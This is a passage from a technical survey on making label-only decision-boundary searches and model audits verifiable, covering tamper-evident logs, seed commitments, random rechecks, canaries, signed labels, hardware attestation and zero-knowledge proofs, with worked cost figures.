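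Changing the last label, at 1.703125, causes no such contradiction. If it becomes "ship", the final bracket runs from 1.703125 to 1.70375. That bracket is also narrower than the tolerance, so the program stops at the same place and reports 1.70375. The error is harmless here because the bracket was already narrow.

The overstatement can be much larger in a search that tests each new direction once. Suppose the best distance so far is 1.2 when the search reaches the last of 1,000 directions. The query at 1.199 returns a flipped label, and 11 more queries bring the distance down to 0.7. The searcher could change the flipped label back to the original, delete the 11 entries after it and recompute the last hash. The shortened log would replay without error but overstate the distance by 71%.

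Sending the current head to an outside party every 50 queries would limit this kind of editing to the entries since the last head was sent. It wouldn't expose a searcher who recorded false labels from the start. Someone could run the program on a different classifier, or make up an answer to each query as it comes, and every step would still follow from the recorded labels. Liu makes the general point that re-executing a record can't establish that the recorder was honest. Checking the labels requires further queries to the model or a proof from the provider.

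The checker also can't detect a change from one flipped label to another, say from "plane" to "truck", if the program only compares each label with that of x₀.

### Choosing among seeds

Deleting a query from the middle of a log usually breaks the sequence of steps. Without entry 8, for example, the search would appear to jump from 0.32 to 1.28, which a growth factor of 2 doesn't allow. Leaving out an entire run is much harder to detect, since each run has its own complete and valid log.

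In the earlier flat-boundary example for a CIFAR-10 picture, the best of 1,000 random directions typically reached the boundary at 17 times the true distance. A searcher who repeats this with 100 seeds and reports only the worst run can raise that factor to over 21, which makes the model look more robust. Reporting only the best run lowers it to about 13, but the published log would then show about 1,090 queries for a result that took 109,000.

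*We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) treats choosing the best of many seeds as safe when the aim is to select a model. Keeping the closest flipped input from many runs is just as legitimate if the searcher reports all the runs and the total number of queries. Selecting seeds is riskier when comparing methods. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2025) uses the term "seed hacking" for picking the few seeds that make a new method appear better than an old one. If the methods are equally good and a statistical test has a 5% false-positive rate, someone who tries 20 independent sets of seeds has a 64% chance of at least one false success.

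This can happen without intent to deceive. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) points out that researchers who keep adjusting a model may be searching for a lucky seed without realising it. A searcher who restarts with a different growth factor after a disappointing run may be doing the same. The paper recommends reporting the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum over several seeds.

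### Committing before the first query

The searcher can publish the header's hash before the search and the header itself afterwards. This commits the searcher to the seed and settings, because changing either would change the hash. The committed data should also list the starting inputs, the number of runs for each and the stopping rule. Otherwise the searcher could still choose among inputs instead of seeds.

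The commitment alone is weak protection, because the searcher could try 100 seeds in private, commit to the one with the most convenient result, and rerun the search with that seed for the record.

A randomness beacon, a service that publishes a new random number at regular intervals, prevents this kind of rehearsal. The searcher commits to a header that contains the number of a future beacon round instead of a seed, and later computes the seed by hashing that round's value together with the header. Xia and colleagues' protocol uses a beacon this way to choose which training steps to check, although their prototype generates its random numbers locally.

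A public seed creates another problem, because a provider who knows x₀ and the code could work out the directions in advance and prepare answers for them. Alpay and Başaran demonstrate the danger in their own setting. When an adversary knew the seed of their test for matrix products, it could pass off a product that was wrong by 50% of its size. In a boundary search, the searcher can add a long random secret to the calculation:

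seed = H(beacon value, secret, header hash).

The header contains the secret's hash, so the searcher can't change the secret once the beacon value is published. The provider can't compute the seed without the secret, which the searcher reveals after the search.

A searcher could still commit to 100 headers and reveal only one. *Verifiable Random Sampling* (Yeoh, Rethinasamy and colleagues, 2026) considers a client who starts several runs of a protocol and picks the best transcript. Its verifier always takes the first transcript after a specified time. A checker can similarly accept only the first header that a searcher registers for each starting input, but this requires a public register and doesn't stop the searcher from registering others under another name. Beacons also require some trust. According to the paper, users have no general guarantee of fresh values if all of a beacon's operators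 are corrupt, and the parties who produce a blockchain may be able to influence its hashes.

### Timestamps and the provider's count

A timestamping service receives a hash, adds the date and time, and signs the result. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for recording the work of AI agents, uses the standard RFC 3161 timestamp format. A timestamp on the header shows that the searcher had written the header by then, and one on the head shows the same for the finished log. Neither shows when the searcher started writing. Haber and Stornetta describe timestamps in general as evidence only that a document hasn't been back-dated.

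The beacon value limits how many runs the searcher could have made with the seed, because the searcher can't have known the seed before the value was published. If the final timestamp comes ten minutes after publication and the provider accepts ten queries per second, one account can have sent at most 6,000 queries. That is enough for five full runs of 1,091 queries, but not for 100. The calculation doesn't cover queries from other accounts, or private practice runs that helped the searcher choose favourable settings beforehand.

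The provider's records can close part of this gap. If the provider signs a statement that the searcher's account sent 109,100 queries during the study, and the published log contains 1,091, the searcher has to explain the rest. But a count doesn't show which queries are missing or whether the searcher replaced some with others. In *Agentic Witnessing*, both parties keep a hash chain of the same exchange and compare heads whenever they communicate. If the provider signs such a head, the searcher can't later change a query or its recorded answer without the checker noticing.

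This works only if the searcher and the provider are independent. An organisation that tests its own model could leave the same runs out of both records, and a provider unhappy with a result could inflate the count to discredit the searcher. If the weights are public, the searcher can run a private copy that no provider can monitor. The commitment and the beacon still stop the searcher from choosing a favourable seed, but nobody can count the practice runs.

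An independent relay that forwards every query and writes the log itself would make the record harder to manipulate. Brueckner and colleagues apply this principle to an AI research assistant, which has no tool for writing to the log of its own actions. However, the relay's operator would see every input and label, and the log would still omit any queries that bypassed the relay.

### When two machines compute different numbers

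Replaying an accurate log can fail because two computers produce slightly different inputs. The same seed gives different directions if the random number generator differs or the program draws the numbers in another order. Libraries can also change how they turn random bits into Gaussian numbers, so a recorded seed is of little use without the exact generator and version.

Sign vectors avoid most of this trouble. The searcher can hash the seed together with the direction number and a block number, and use each bit of the result as a sign. A CIFAR-10 direction has 3,072 signs, which takes 12 SHA-256 hashes. The checker gets identical signs on any machine and can rebuild direction 700 without generating the 699 before it. Gaussian directions usually need logarithms or similar functions, whose results can differ in the last digits between mathematical libraries. The searcher should store these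 directions and log their hashes, so that the checker can compare the stored directions with regenerated ones and allow for tiny differences.

Ordinary sums can also vary with the order of addition. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics cards often add numbers in parallel and in a changing order. Alpay and Başaran found that two cards of the same model agreed exactly on deterministic calculations, but that some parallel sums varied from run to run. Rounding can also affect the growing steps. Doubling is exact, but with a growth factor of 1.1, multiplying repeatedly may give a different last digit from computing the power directly.

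Any such difference changes the input hash completely. Rounding to 8-bit pixels before hashing removes most of these differences, and it works better when the inputs are computed in higher precision. If the two machines' values for every pixel differ by 6 × 10⁻⁸, a typical rounding error in single precision, about one CIFAR-10 picture in 20 will have a pixel that rounds to a different level. That would cause around 50 mismatches in a log of 1,091 queries. With a difference of 10⁻¹⁶, as in double precision, the chance of even one mismatch in the whole log is about one in ten million. The program should therefore compute its inputs in double precision on an ordinary processor, wherever the classifier runs.

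If a hash still doesn't match, the checker can compare the rebuilt input with the stored one. A difference of one level in one pixel suggests rounding, while a difference across the whole picture suggests another direction or another starting input. On a single ray, the replay can continue from the stored input, since the next step depends only on the label. In HopSkipJump, each iteration builds on the boundary point from the last one, so small differences can accumulate. The checker should therefore start each iteration from the stored boundary point, much as Xia and colleagues reproduced 2,100 training steps exactly by restarting from saved checkpoints. Liu has not tested whether his replay works across different hardware, so anyone planning a long search should first replay a short log on a second machine.

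## Checking a log by querying the model again

A log can replay without error even if the searcher invented every label in it. A checker who can query the model can test the labels by resending logged inputs. Three queries are enough to confirm the reported distance, but checking the rest of the search takes many more.

### Three queries for the reported distance

The checker queries the model on the stored inputs for x₀ and both ends of the winning bracket, and recalculates the distance from those inputs. In the single-ray example, the log records "ship" at x₀, "ship" at 1.7025 and "plane" at 1.703125. If the model still returns these labels, the input at 1.703125 is flipped, so the boundary distance is at most 1.703125.

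The upper bound doesn't depend on the unflipped end, but querying that end shows that the label changes between the two ends, so the searcher didn't stop well beyond a crossing. The three answers give no information about the other 18 entries. The searcher could have made those entries up, or could have found a closer flipped input and left it out of the log.

### Random rechecks

Suppose a share f of the log's entries have false labels. An entry picked at random has a true label with probability 1 − f, so k independent picks all miss the false ones with probability (1 − f)ᵏ. The checker therefore catches at least one with probability

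1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

| Share of false entries | 30 rechecks | 300 rechecks | 3,000 rechecks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |

The checker should pick the entries only after the searcher has published the head of the log. Otherwise the searcher could falsify just the entries that nobody will check.

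Picking each entry at most once helps a little in a short log. If one of 1,091 entries is false, rechecking 300 different entries has a 27% chance (300/1,091) of finding it. Raising this to 95% takes 1,037 rechecks, almost as many queries as the search itself.

### One false "unflipped" and what to recheck first

A single false entry can hide a much closer point. In the earlier example with 1,000 directions, changing one flipped label to the starting label raised the reported distance from 0.7 to 1.2. Random rechecks can therefore easily miss a deliberate change to one entry, although they are good at exposing an invented log.

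A false "flipped" does less damage in a search along rays. If it becomes the reported result, the endpoint check exposes it. If it doesn't, the search went on to find a closer flipped input, and the false entry no longer affects the bound. The checker should therefore concentrate on unflipped answers, in this order:

1. Check x₀ and the two ends of the winning bracket.
2. Check the unflipped answers that made the search drop a direction, starting with the last ones in the log. A searcher who edits a finished log can change these without having to invent later entries.
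3. Check the unflipped answers on the winning ray, such as those at 0.64 and 1.28 in the single-ray example.
4. Pick from the remaining entries at random.

About 990 of the 1,091 entries in the 1,000-direction example fall under step 2. Many were logged when the best distance was still larger than the final one. For these, the checker can instead query the same direction just inside the final distance. This tests whether there is a closer point in that direction, though it no longer tests the logged label.

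For methods that estimate normals, the checker should use a different order and start with the boundary point at the end of each iteration, because one false label among 1,000 probes barely changes the average.

### Claims about averages

Rechecking works much better for a claim about an average, such as the share of applicants that a model refuses, because changing one answer cannot move an average far. The protocols in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* use this to let the model's owner run most of the evaluations. In the simplest protocol, the checker chooses a large random sample and the owner returns a result for each input. The checker compares the average of these results with the claim and re-evaluates a few of the inputs, picked at random.

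Suppose the checker accepts a difference of up to one percentage point between the claim and the sample's average. With 9,600 inputs, the sampling error is at most one point about 95% of the time. When it is, and the claim is wrong by three points, the sample's true average is at least two points from the claim, so the owner has to falsify at least 1% of the results to pass. Rechecking 300 inputs instead of all 9,600 catches this 95% of the time.

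Let g be the gap between the error the checker tolerates and the error it must catch. The number of evaluations grows in proportion to 1/g² for the owner but only 1/g for the checker, and the paper proves that no protocol can improve on these rates. It also proves that if the inputs come from a real population, the checker still has to collect around 1/g² of them. With a public generator of artificial inputs, around 1/g is enough, but the result then describes the artificial inputs. In both cases the owner must not change the model after learning the sample.

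A boundary distance is a minimum, so these protocols can't certify it for one starting input. They can be used to check a claim about many inputs, such as that the stated search finds a flipped input within a distance of 0.5 for half of all applicants. Evaluating one applicant requires a whole search. The checker can confirm that a search succeeded with two queries, at x₀ and at the flipped input, but has to repeat the search to confirm that it failed. If each search takes 1,091 queries and half of them failed, rechecking 300 applicants would take about 164,000 queries, compared with 10.5 million for the whole sample.

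### When honest labels differ

A mismatch doesn't prove that anyone lied. Two scores almost tie near the boundary, so a tiny numerical difference can change the label, and bisection is designed to produce such inputs. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) studied ties in language models, which choose the next token (a word or part of a word) much as a classifier chooses a label. Ties would almost never happen if scores were exact real numbers, but the researchers found many, which they attribute to rounding and to variation in how servers run the models. According to research they cite, the answers vary because the number of requests a busy server processes together changes. Different hardware or software can also change an answer.

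The size of the unreliable zone depends on the model. If numerical noise shifts the margin between the two scores by up to ν, and the margin changes by G per unit of distance along the ray, labels can vary within ν/G of the crossing. With ν = 0.0001 and G = 0.1, that distance is 0.001 on each side, equal to the tolerance in the worked example, so the labels at both ends of the final bracket could change.

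A searcher who sees only labels knows neither number, but can find a reliable bracket by repeating queries:

1. Query the flipped end 30 times, spread over several hours so that the queries are less likely to reach the same machine under the same load.
2. If any answer is the starting label, move outwards by a margin, such as 0.01, and repeat. Report the first distance at which all 30 answers are flipped.
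3. Move the unflipped end inwards in the same way until all 30 answers are the starting label.

If the 30 answers are independent, the chance of a different label is below 10% per query by the 3/N limit. One outward step in the example loses little precision, since it raises the upper bound only from 1.703125 to 1.713125, an increase of 0.6%.

When a recheck disagrees with the log, the checker can query that input five times and take the majority. If each answer is right 90% of the time, the majority is wrong 0.9% of the time. If the answers split almost evenly, more repeats won't determine the label, so the checker should record it as unstable. Whoever runs the search should write the margin and the number of repeats in the header beforehand, so that nobody can choose them to suit the result.

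An experiment with AI workflows suggests that the margin matters more than the number of repeats. In *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (Alimoğlu, 2026), a challenger repeats a logged step several times and accepts the logged output if its median distance from the new outputs is below a threshold. With two possible labels, this amounts to a majority vote. One fixed threshold accepted 44 of 45 honest outputs, but also 27 of 29 fabricated ones with five repeats. More repeats didn't help, because the fabricated outputs were within the threshold. A threshold calculated from the variation of each step caught 19 of the 29. It rejected no honest outputs with five repeats, but 3 of 15 with three. In a boundary search, a margin of 0.1 would let a searcher shift the reported distance by up to 0.1 unnoticed, so the margin should be no wider than the measured variation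 requires.

A margin also helps to judge a mismatch on a dropped direction. Suppose the log records "unflipped" at 1.199 but the recheck gives "flipped". The checker then queries the same direction at 1.189. If the model returns the starting label there, the discrepancy is probably a near-tie and hardly affects the result. If the label is still flipped, the log is missing a clearly closer point, whatever the cause.

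Checkers can also set an allowance for mismatches across the whole log. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does this to test whether resellers of language model access deliver the model they advertise. It first measures how often the genuine model disagrees with its own earlier answers, and takes a 99% upper confidence bound on that rate. It rejects the reseller only if that many mismatches or more would have less than a 5% chance at the upper bound. For example, if an honest rerun of 300 logged queries gives two mismatches, the upper bound is 2.8%, and a checker who rechecks 300 entries would reject the log only at 14 or more mismatches.

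This rule would accept a log with 13 deliberately false entries, so it is suitable only for detecting invented logs or the wrong model. To catch a single false entry, the checker should excuse mismatches only within the margin of a known crossing. A mismatch farther away that persists when the query is repeated needs an explanation, even if it is the only mismatch in the log.

### Boundary points as a test of model change

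One possible explanation is that the provider updated the model after the search. The checker can test this with brackets. Suppose the label changes once along a ray, between an unflipped end a and a flipped end b, and an update moves the point of change. If that point moves closer to x₀ than a, the label at a becomes flipped, and if it moves beyond b, the label at b returns to the starting label. Querying a and b again therefore detects any shift larger than the bracket's width, as long as the bracket is wide enough to avoid unstable labels.

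Rechecking twenty such brackets around different inputs takes 40 queries. If they all hold while other entries fail, a model update is a less likely explanation for the failures. The checker should measure these brackets itself before the search starts, because a searcher could invent brackets that appear to have shifted and blame false labels on an update.

In *TamperNN*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) tested how well boundary inputs reveal changes to a network when only labels are visible. They chose sets of 100 inputs, called markers, in four ways and modified three networks that read handwritten digits. The modifications included storing the weights less precisely, setting small weights to zero, training on a little new data and adding a hidden watermark. They separately tested a network with a trojan, a hidden rule that produces a chosen label when a trigger appears. The table gives one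 example result for each kind of marker. The rates come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the kinds of marker.

| Markers | What choosing them requires | Share whose label changed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test pictures | Some pictures | Under 2% in every test except the trojan, where it was 5% |
| Pictures with every pixel randomly black or white | The input format | About 45% with the trojan |
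| Test pictures whose labels change when every weight moves slightly | The weights | Up to half after further training |
| Test pictures moved just across the boundary | The weights | Up to 86% after watermarking |

The trojan changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. A 99% chance of detecting it would take about 86 ordinary pictures, but only eight random black-and-white ones, according to the formula for random rechecks. That formula assumes that markers change independently, which is doubtful for markers near the same part of the boundary.

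Some modifications were too small to detect. When Le Merrer and Trédan set only the smallest weights of one network to zero, its accuracy changed by 0.02% and none of their 100 markers changed label. With an even smaller modification, they found no test picture with a different label. They also assume that an unmodified model always returns the same labels, so their test does not allow for labels that vary without any modification.

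Later methods choose their inputs more deliberately. *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models* moves each input towards the place where the regions of several chosen labels meet, by spreading the probability as evenly as possible over those labels. In *SDBF*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2025) look for places where the boundary is steep and spread their inputs over different parts of the boundary. They report that this is more sensitive and takes less computation than earlier methods that read only labels. A label-only searcher can't measure steepness, but it can spread the control brackets over many starting inputs and pairs of labels.

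Chauvin and colleagues find their test inputs without access to the model's weights or scores. They send short random prompts to a language model three times each, with sampling randomness set as low as possible, and keep any prompt that produces more than one first token. For these border inputs, two or more tokens are nearly tied as the most likely. Even a small change to the model usually breaks the tie, so that the model gives the same answer each time. For each of five border inputs, they record 50 answers as a reference and later compare them with three new ones.

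Three answers to one prompt would be too few, because if two tokens are exactly tied, all three agree a quarter of the time even though nothing has changed. With ten answers, this falls to 0.2%. Averaging over five prompts also reduces the problem.

On nine open models with controlled modifications, the test gave a modified model a higher score than an unmodified one about 90% of the time, and 87% of the time when the modification was a single training step. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year. At that price, the best competing method without access to scores reached 61%, and it reached 88% only at $67 a year. Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One provider's public list of updates confirmed one of these changes.

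### A provider who answers auditors differently

All these checks assume that the provider gives the checker the same labels as its users. A dishonest provider can store its answers to the searcher and repeat them to the checker. Boundary searches are easy to recognise because they consist of long series of near-copies of one input. A provider that recognises one could return the starting label for every input within a chosen distance of x₀. The log would then pass every recheck, while ordinary users received different labels.

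*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about a similar practice. According to Reuters, Meta tracked the keywords that Japanese regulators used to look for fraudulent advertisements, then ran the same searches and deleted what it found.

Just a few false answers can change the result of an audit. Suppose an auditor compares approval rates for two groups of 200 people each. Each changed answer moves one group's rate by 1/200, or half a percentage point, so a provider whose gap is one point above the limit can pass by changing two answers.

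An auditor can include canaries, which are inputs whose true labels it already knows, for example from the provider's public service. If m of n answers are false, and the provider fails to recognise a canary with probability q, then k canaries reveal the manipulation with probability

1 − (1 − qm/n)ᵏ.

This is the formula for random rechecks with f = qm/n. With two false answers in 400, five canaries and q = 0.8, it gives only 2%.

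Godinot and colleagues therefore propose hiding from the provider which answers the auditor reads. The auditor and the provider agree on a large set of candidate inputs, and the provider labels all of them and commits to the labels. The auditor then looks up a secret random sample through private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that returns an entry without revealing which one. Looking up one entry in a 128 MiB database took about 28 milliseconds.

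In an example with 2,000 candidates in two equal groups and a secret sample of 400, a provider hiding the same one-point gap can be 95% sure of passing, by their formula, if it changes 220 labels. That is 11% of all labels, and five canaries would catch it 37% of the time. However, 220 changes are enough for the provider to pass with that certainty, and it may need far fewer. Changing ten labels would reduce the gap among all candidates to the limit, and the provider would then pass up to about half the time. Ten in 2,000 is the same share as two in 400, so the canaries would again catch it only 2% of the time. The protocol mainly penalises a provider that wants to be nearly certain of passing.

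Godinot and colleagues applied the formulas to three datasets and often found about twice the detection probability of an ordinary audit. For the dataset with the smallest minority group, detection remained very unlikely even with 50 canaries. They also describe earlier work in which auditors use prior knowledge of the true labels to detect manipulation. This method works only if the provider doesn't know exactly what the auditor knows.

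The secret lookup only partly suits a boundary search. The provider has to label the candidates in advance, so the searcher can use a fixed list of directions and distances but can't choose new directions based on earlier answers. The provider also sees every candidate, so if most of them surround one x₀, it can still falsify every label near that input. Adding candidates around many other starting inputs makes this harder, but only canaries can expose the false labels.

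The protocol also needs a regulator who can require the provider to take part, and candidates that represent the people the model affects. The commitment stops the provider from changing labels during the audit, but those labels may have been false from the start. Canaries are the auditor's only way to compare them with the model that users receive, so the auditor needs a source of true labels that the provider can't connect with the audit.

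## Proving the logged answers without repeating the queries

A checker can recheck a log by repeating its queries only if the model still runs and the provider gives auditors the same labels as everyone else. If the provider attaches evidence to every label it returns, a checker can verify the labels years later without sending a query or seeing the weights.

The evidence has to refer to a fixed model, so the provider first publishes a commitment C to its weights, for example a hash of the weights and a random salt. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) requires a commitment to be hiding, so that C reveals nothing about the weights, and binding, so that the provider can't find other weights that match C. Three kinds of evidence can then connect a label to C.

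| Evidence | What it shows | What the checker has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's signature | The provider returned this label for this input and named C as the model | The provider |
| Hardware attestation | A known program, loaded with the weights behind C, computed the label | The chip, its manufacturer and the program |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The weights behind C give this input this label | The mathematics and software of the proof system |

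### Signed labels

A digital signature is a short value that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message. Anyone with the matching public key can check it. For one label query, the procedure is:

1. The provider publishes C and its public key.
2. The searcher sends an input.
3. The provider returns the label with a signature on the input's hash, the label and C.
4. The searcher checks the signature and stores it in the log entry.
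5. The checker repeats the signature check while replaying the log.

If the provider signs each answer, the searcher can't invent labels, which a replay alone wouldn't detect, and the provider can't deny having given them. If the signed message also includes a running count of the account's queries, deleting an entry leaves a visible gap in the count. With a common type of 64-byte signature, a log of 1,091 queries grows by only about 70 KB.

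However, the provider can sign a false label as easily as a true one. Including C in the message makes a false label riskier to sign, because a later proof that the weights behind C give a different label would show that the provider signed a false statement.

### Protected hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip can also sign a report on what runs there, which engineers call attestation. A provider could use it as follows:

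1. The chip's manufacturer builds in a secret key and certifies the matching public key.
2. The provider loads the classifier program into the protected area, and the chip hashes the program.
3. The program loads the weights, confirms that they match C and creates a signing key of its own.
4. The chip signs a report containing the program's hash and the program's public key.
5. The program signs each input's hash together with the label and C. The checker verifies this signature and the chip's report.

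The checker also has to compare the program's hash with published source code, and either read that code or rely on someone who has. A program that returned "ship" for every input near x₀ would get an equally valid report. Anyone who extracts the chip's key can also sign false reports. Attestation is faster than computing a proof, because the classifier runs as an ordinary program.

### A zero-knowledge proof of one label

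Suppose a searcher sends an input x and the provider returns "plane". The input, the label, C and the network's architecture are public, while the weights and the salt are secret. The provider claims to know weights that match C and give x the label "plane". A zero-knowledge proof is a file that convinces a checker of this claim without revealing the weights. It has three properties:

- Completeness means that if the claim is true and the provider follows the procedure, the checker accepts the proof.
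- Soundness means that if the weights behind C actually give x the label "ship", a provider with realistic computing power has only a negligible chance of getting a proof of "plane" accepted.
- Zero knowledge means that the proof reveals nothing about the weights beyond what the label itself reveals.

Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) note in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* that their proofs hide the weights but not the architecture. The other systems described here also make the architecture public.

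To make such a proof, the provider's software turns the network's calculation into equations between whole numbers. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, describe how ezkl, a tool that converts many kinds of model, does this. To prove a weighted sum, ezkl lists the running totals and requires each to equal the previous total plus the next product. For functions such as ReLU, it shows that each pair of input and output appears in a table of the function's values.

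The last step is to prove which score is highest. Suppose the scores are 4 for "ship", 7 for "plane" and 2 for "bird", and the provider claims a maximum of 7. The equations subtract 6, one less than the claimed maximum, from every score and replace negative results with 0, which leaves 0, 1 and 0. Every result must be 0 or 1, and at least one must be 1. If the provider claimed a maximum of 4, the results would be 1, 4 and 0, and the 4 would break this rule. A claim of 8 would also break it, because every result would be 0. One more equation shows that the score for "plane" equals the maximum.

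If "ship" and "plane" both scored 7, either label would satisfy these equations, so the provider has to include a rule for ties. Ties are likely near the boundary because the proof system rounds the scores.

Rounding can also change the label. Yadav and colleagues kept four decimal places of each weight, which lowered their networks' test accuracy by about one percentage point. If the provider answers queries with the original model but proves them with the rounded one, it may be unable to prove some labels near the boundary that it reported honestly. The searcher should therefore query the rounded model, and C should refer to the rounded weights. *Sable* (2026), a proof system for language models, specifies every rounding step, so near-ties would resolve the same way each time. It isn't zero-knowledge yet, so it doesn't suit a provider that must keep its weights secret.

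The provider can send the label immediately and the proof later, which South and colleagues call "predict, then prove". This suits a boundary search because each new input depends on earlier labels, and waiting for a proof after every query would slow the search. Once the search is over, the provider can compute the proofs in parallel.

South and colleagues point out that their proofs need no particular hardware, but the proofs do need public parameters, which a group of people create from secret random numbers. Anyone who knew all of those numbers could forge proofs, but one contributor deleting their share is enough to prevent this.

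### What the proofs cost

In 2024, South and colleagues measured how long it takes to prove single outputs of several small models. The table multiplies these times by 1,000 queries and by the three queries of the winning bracket (x₀ and the bracket's two ends). The last row is for FlashProve, a newer prototype for language models, and assumes that each query uses 1,024 tokens and is answered with a label.

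| Model | Prove one label | Check one label | Prove 1,000 labels | Prove the winning bracket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, 3,600 parameters | 0.3 s | 0.02 s | 5 minutes | 0.9 s |
| Convolutional network, 19,800 parameters | 3.1 s | 0.03 s | 52 minutes | 9.3 s |
| nanoGPT, a small language model, 250,000 parameters | 46 minutes | 2.7 s | 32 days | 2.3 hours |
| Llama 4 Maverick with FlashProve, 17 billion active parameters | 9.3 s | 17 s | 2.6 hours | 28 s |

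For the convolutional network, the 1,000 proofs take up 15 MB, and a checker can verify them in 30 seconds. The provider does nearly all the computation and also needs a lot of memory, since the file for making proofs takes up 390 MB for this network and 219 GB for nanoGPT. The resources needed for proving depend on how many operations the model performs, so the number of parameters is a poor guide to them. A recurrent network with 29,000 parameters took 35 seconds per proof, 11 times as long as the convolutional network.

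Proving the winning bracket establishes the reported distance and takes over 300 times less work than proving 1,000 labels. The checker can ask for proofs of a random sample of the other labels instead of rechecking them. For the convolutional network, 300 proofs take 15.5 minutes and are as likely to expose false labels as 300 random rechecks. Unlike rechecks, proofs can also expose false labels when the provider repeats its false answers to the checker.

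Anthropic's *frontier red team* page presents FlashProve as progress on zkSNARKs, which are short zero-knowledge proofs that need no exchange of messages. Anthropic developed the system with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports that the system proves about 110 tokens per second using 24 processor cores and one H100, an Nvidia data-centre graphics card. Per graphics card, this is about 72 times slower than running the model without proofs, and 94 times slower at the heaviest load they tested.

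Before its first proof, the provider commits to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes. The commitment covers roughly 16 million requests, far more than a boundary search needs. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a design that applies a new mask to the weights for every proof, so the weights' secrecy doesn't weaken as the number of proofs grows.

The checker has more work to do here. Each proof is 18.78 MB, so 1,000 proofs would take up almost 19 GB. Checking them one at a time on 24 processor threads would take 4.7 hours. But a single thread can check a proof in 21 seconds, so a checker with enough memory could verify 24 proofs at once, one per thread, and finish in about 15 minutes.

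Proving times have fallen quickly. *Sable* lists 30.2 trillionths of a second per parameter and token for zkLLM, a 2024 system that ran on an older graphics card, and 0.56 trillionths for FlashProve, counting only active parameters. FlashProve is still a prototype. Its developers proved the protocol's completeness, soundness and zero-knowledge properties in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, but they don't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. The repository includes a slow verifier written in Lean, which agreed with the fast one on every test proof.

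### Proving a whole search with the weights

A provider can also run the search itself and prove that it followed the stated procedure. *ExpProof* is the closest published system to this. It proves that explanations of single decisions, such as a refused loan, were computed correctly using LIME, a method that samples inputs around the applicant's record and fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs. If the applicant is far from the boundary, all the samples have the same label and the explanation is empty. Yadav and colleagues therefore first look for a nearby input with a different label and sample around that instead.

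They considered Growing Spheres for this search but rejected it because it would need too many proven classifier calls. Their own version works as follows:

1. During set-up, the provider commits to the weights and to a secret random number.
2. The customer sends a record and a second random number.
3. The provider adds the two numbers and uses a hash function to turn the sum into random directions. Since each party supplies part of the seed, neither can choose the directions.
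4. The provider evaluates the classifier at equal steps along every direction and keeps the closest flipped point.
5. It proves the directions, the labels, the choice of the closest point and the explanation together.

For a network with two hidden layers of 16 units (fewer than 700 parameters), generating the proof took 4.85 minutes on a 64-processor server without explicit parallel computing. The customer could check it in 0.30 seconds. Proving the explanation without the boundary search took 1.17 minutes, so the search added about 3.7 minutes.

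A proof can be correct even if the search it covers was poor. Yadav and colleagues started with five directions and reduced the number as long as every test input still had a flipped point. With 20 features and a flat boundary, the shortest of five random rays to the boundary is typically about four times as long as the boundary distance. Yadav and colleagues also define the step size as the smallest boundary distance of any input in the population, which would be almost zero if any input were close to the boundary. In their tests, they instead tried steps from 0.01 to 0.15 and kept the smallest one that found a flipped point for all 50 inputs.

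Growing steps and bisection would reduce the computation needed for the proof on long rays. The equations for a proof have a fixed size, so they must cover the longest possible search even if the label changes early. Fixed steps of 0.01 up to a distance of 55.4 need 5,540 evaluations per direction, while doubling the step size and then bisecting to a tolerance of 0.001 needs at most 29. With or without a proof, this faster method can miss stretches of flipped labels that fixed steps would catch.

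An auditor could choose the search method. In the protocol of Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, an auditor sends any function of the model and its training data, and the provider returns the function's output with a proof. The function could be a label-only search with the auditor's own settings, though the provider would still have to prove every evaluation the search requires.

### Proving a whole search from signed labels

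The searcher can't produce any of these proofs without the weights, but can prove how it used the answers if the provider signs them. Goldwasser and Kalai (2026), in *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*, study programs that consult an outside source, which they call an oracle. For a boundary search, the oracle is the classifier. The proof would develop as follows:

1. The searcher fixes the program, the settings and x₀, and starts with a proof of this initial state.
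2. The program requests a label, and the provider returns it with a signature.
3. The program uses the label to update its bracket, its current direction and its best distance.
4. The searcher updates the proof so that it covers this step as well, including the validity of the signature. It doesn't need the earlier steps for this.
5. At the end, the searcher publishes the result and the final proof, and anyone with the provider's public key can check them.

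The checker doesn't need the log or any label queries. The proof's length grows with the program's memory use and only with the logarithm of its running time. A search needs little memory if it stores only the current direction, the bracket and the best input so far. Soundness depends on the difficulty of "learning with errors", the problem of finding a hidden list of numbers from slightly inaccurate equations.

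Such a proof rules out invented labels and skipped steps within the run. It doesn't show that the provider's signed labels are true or that the searcher made only one run.

Unsigned labels don't allow the same saving. Goldwasser and Kalai cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that, for arbitrary programs, a short proof can't let a checker make far fewer queries than the original program, because a single false answer may change the result. Goldwasser and Kalai avoid this limit for robust programs, whose result can be false only if at least a share ε of the answers are false. The checker then needs a number of queries proportional to 1/ε and a secret key that hides which answers it will check.

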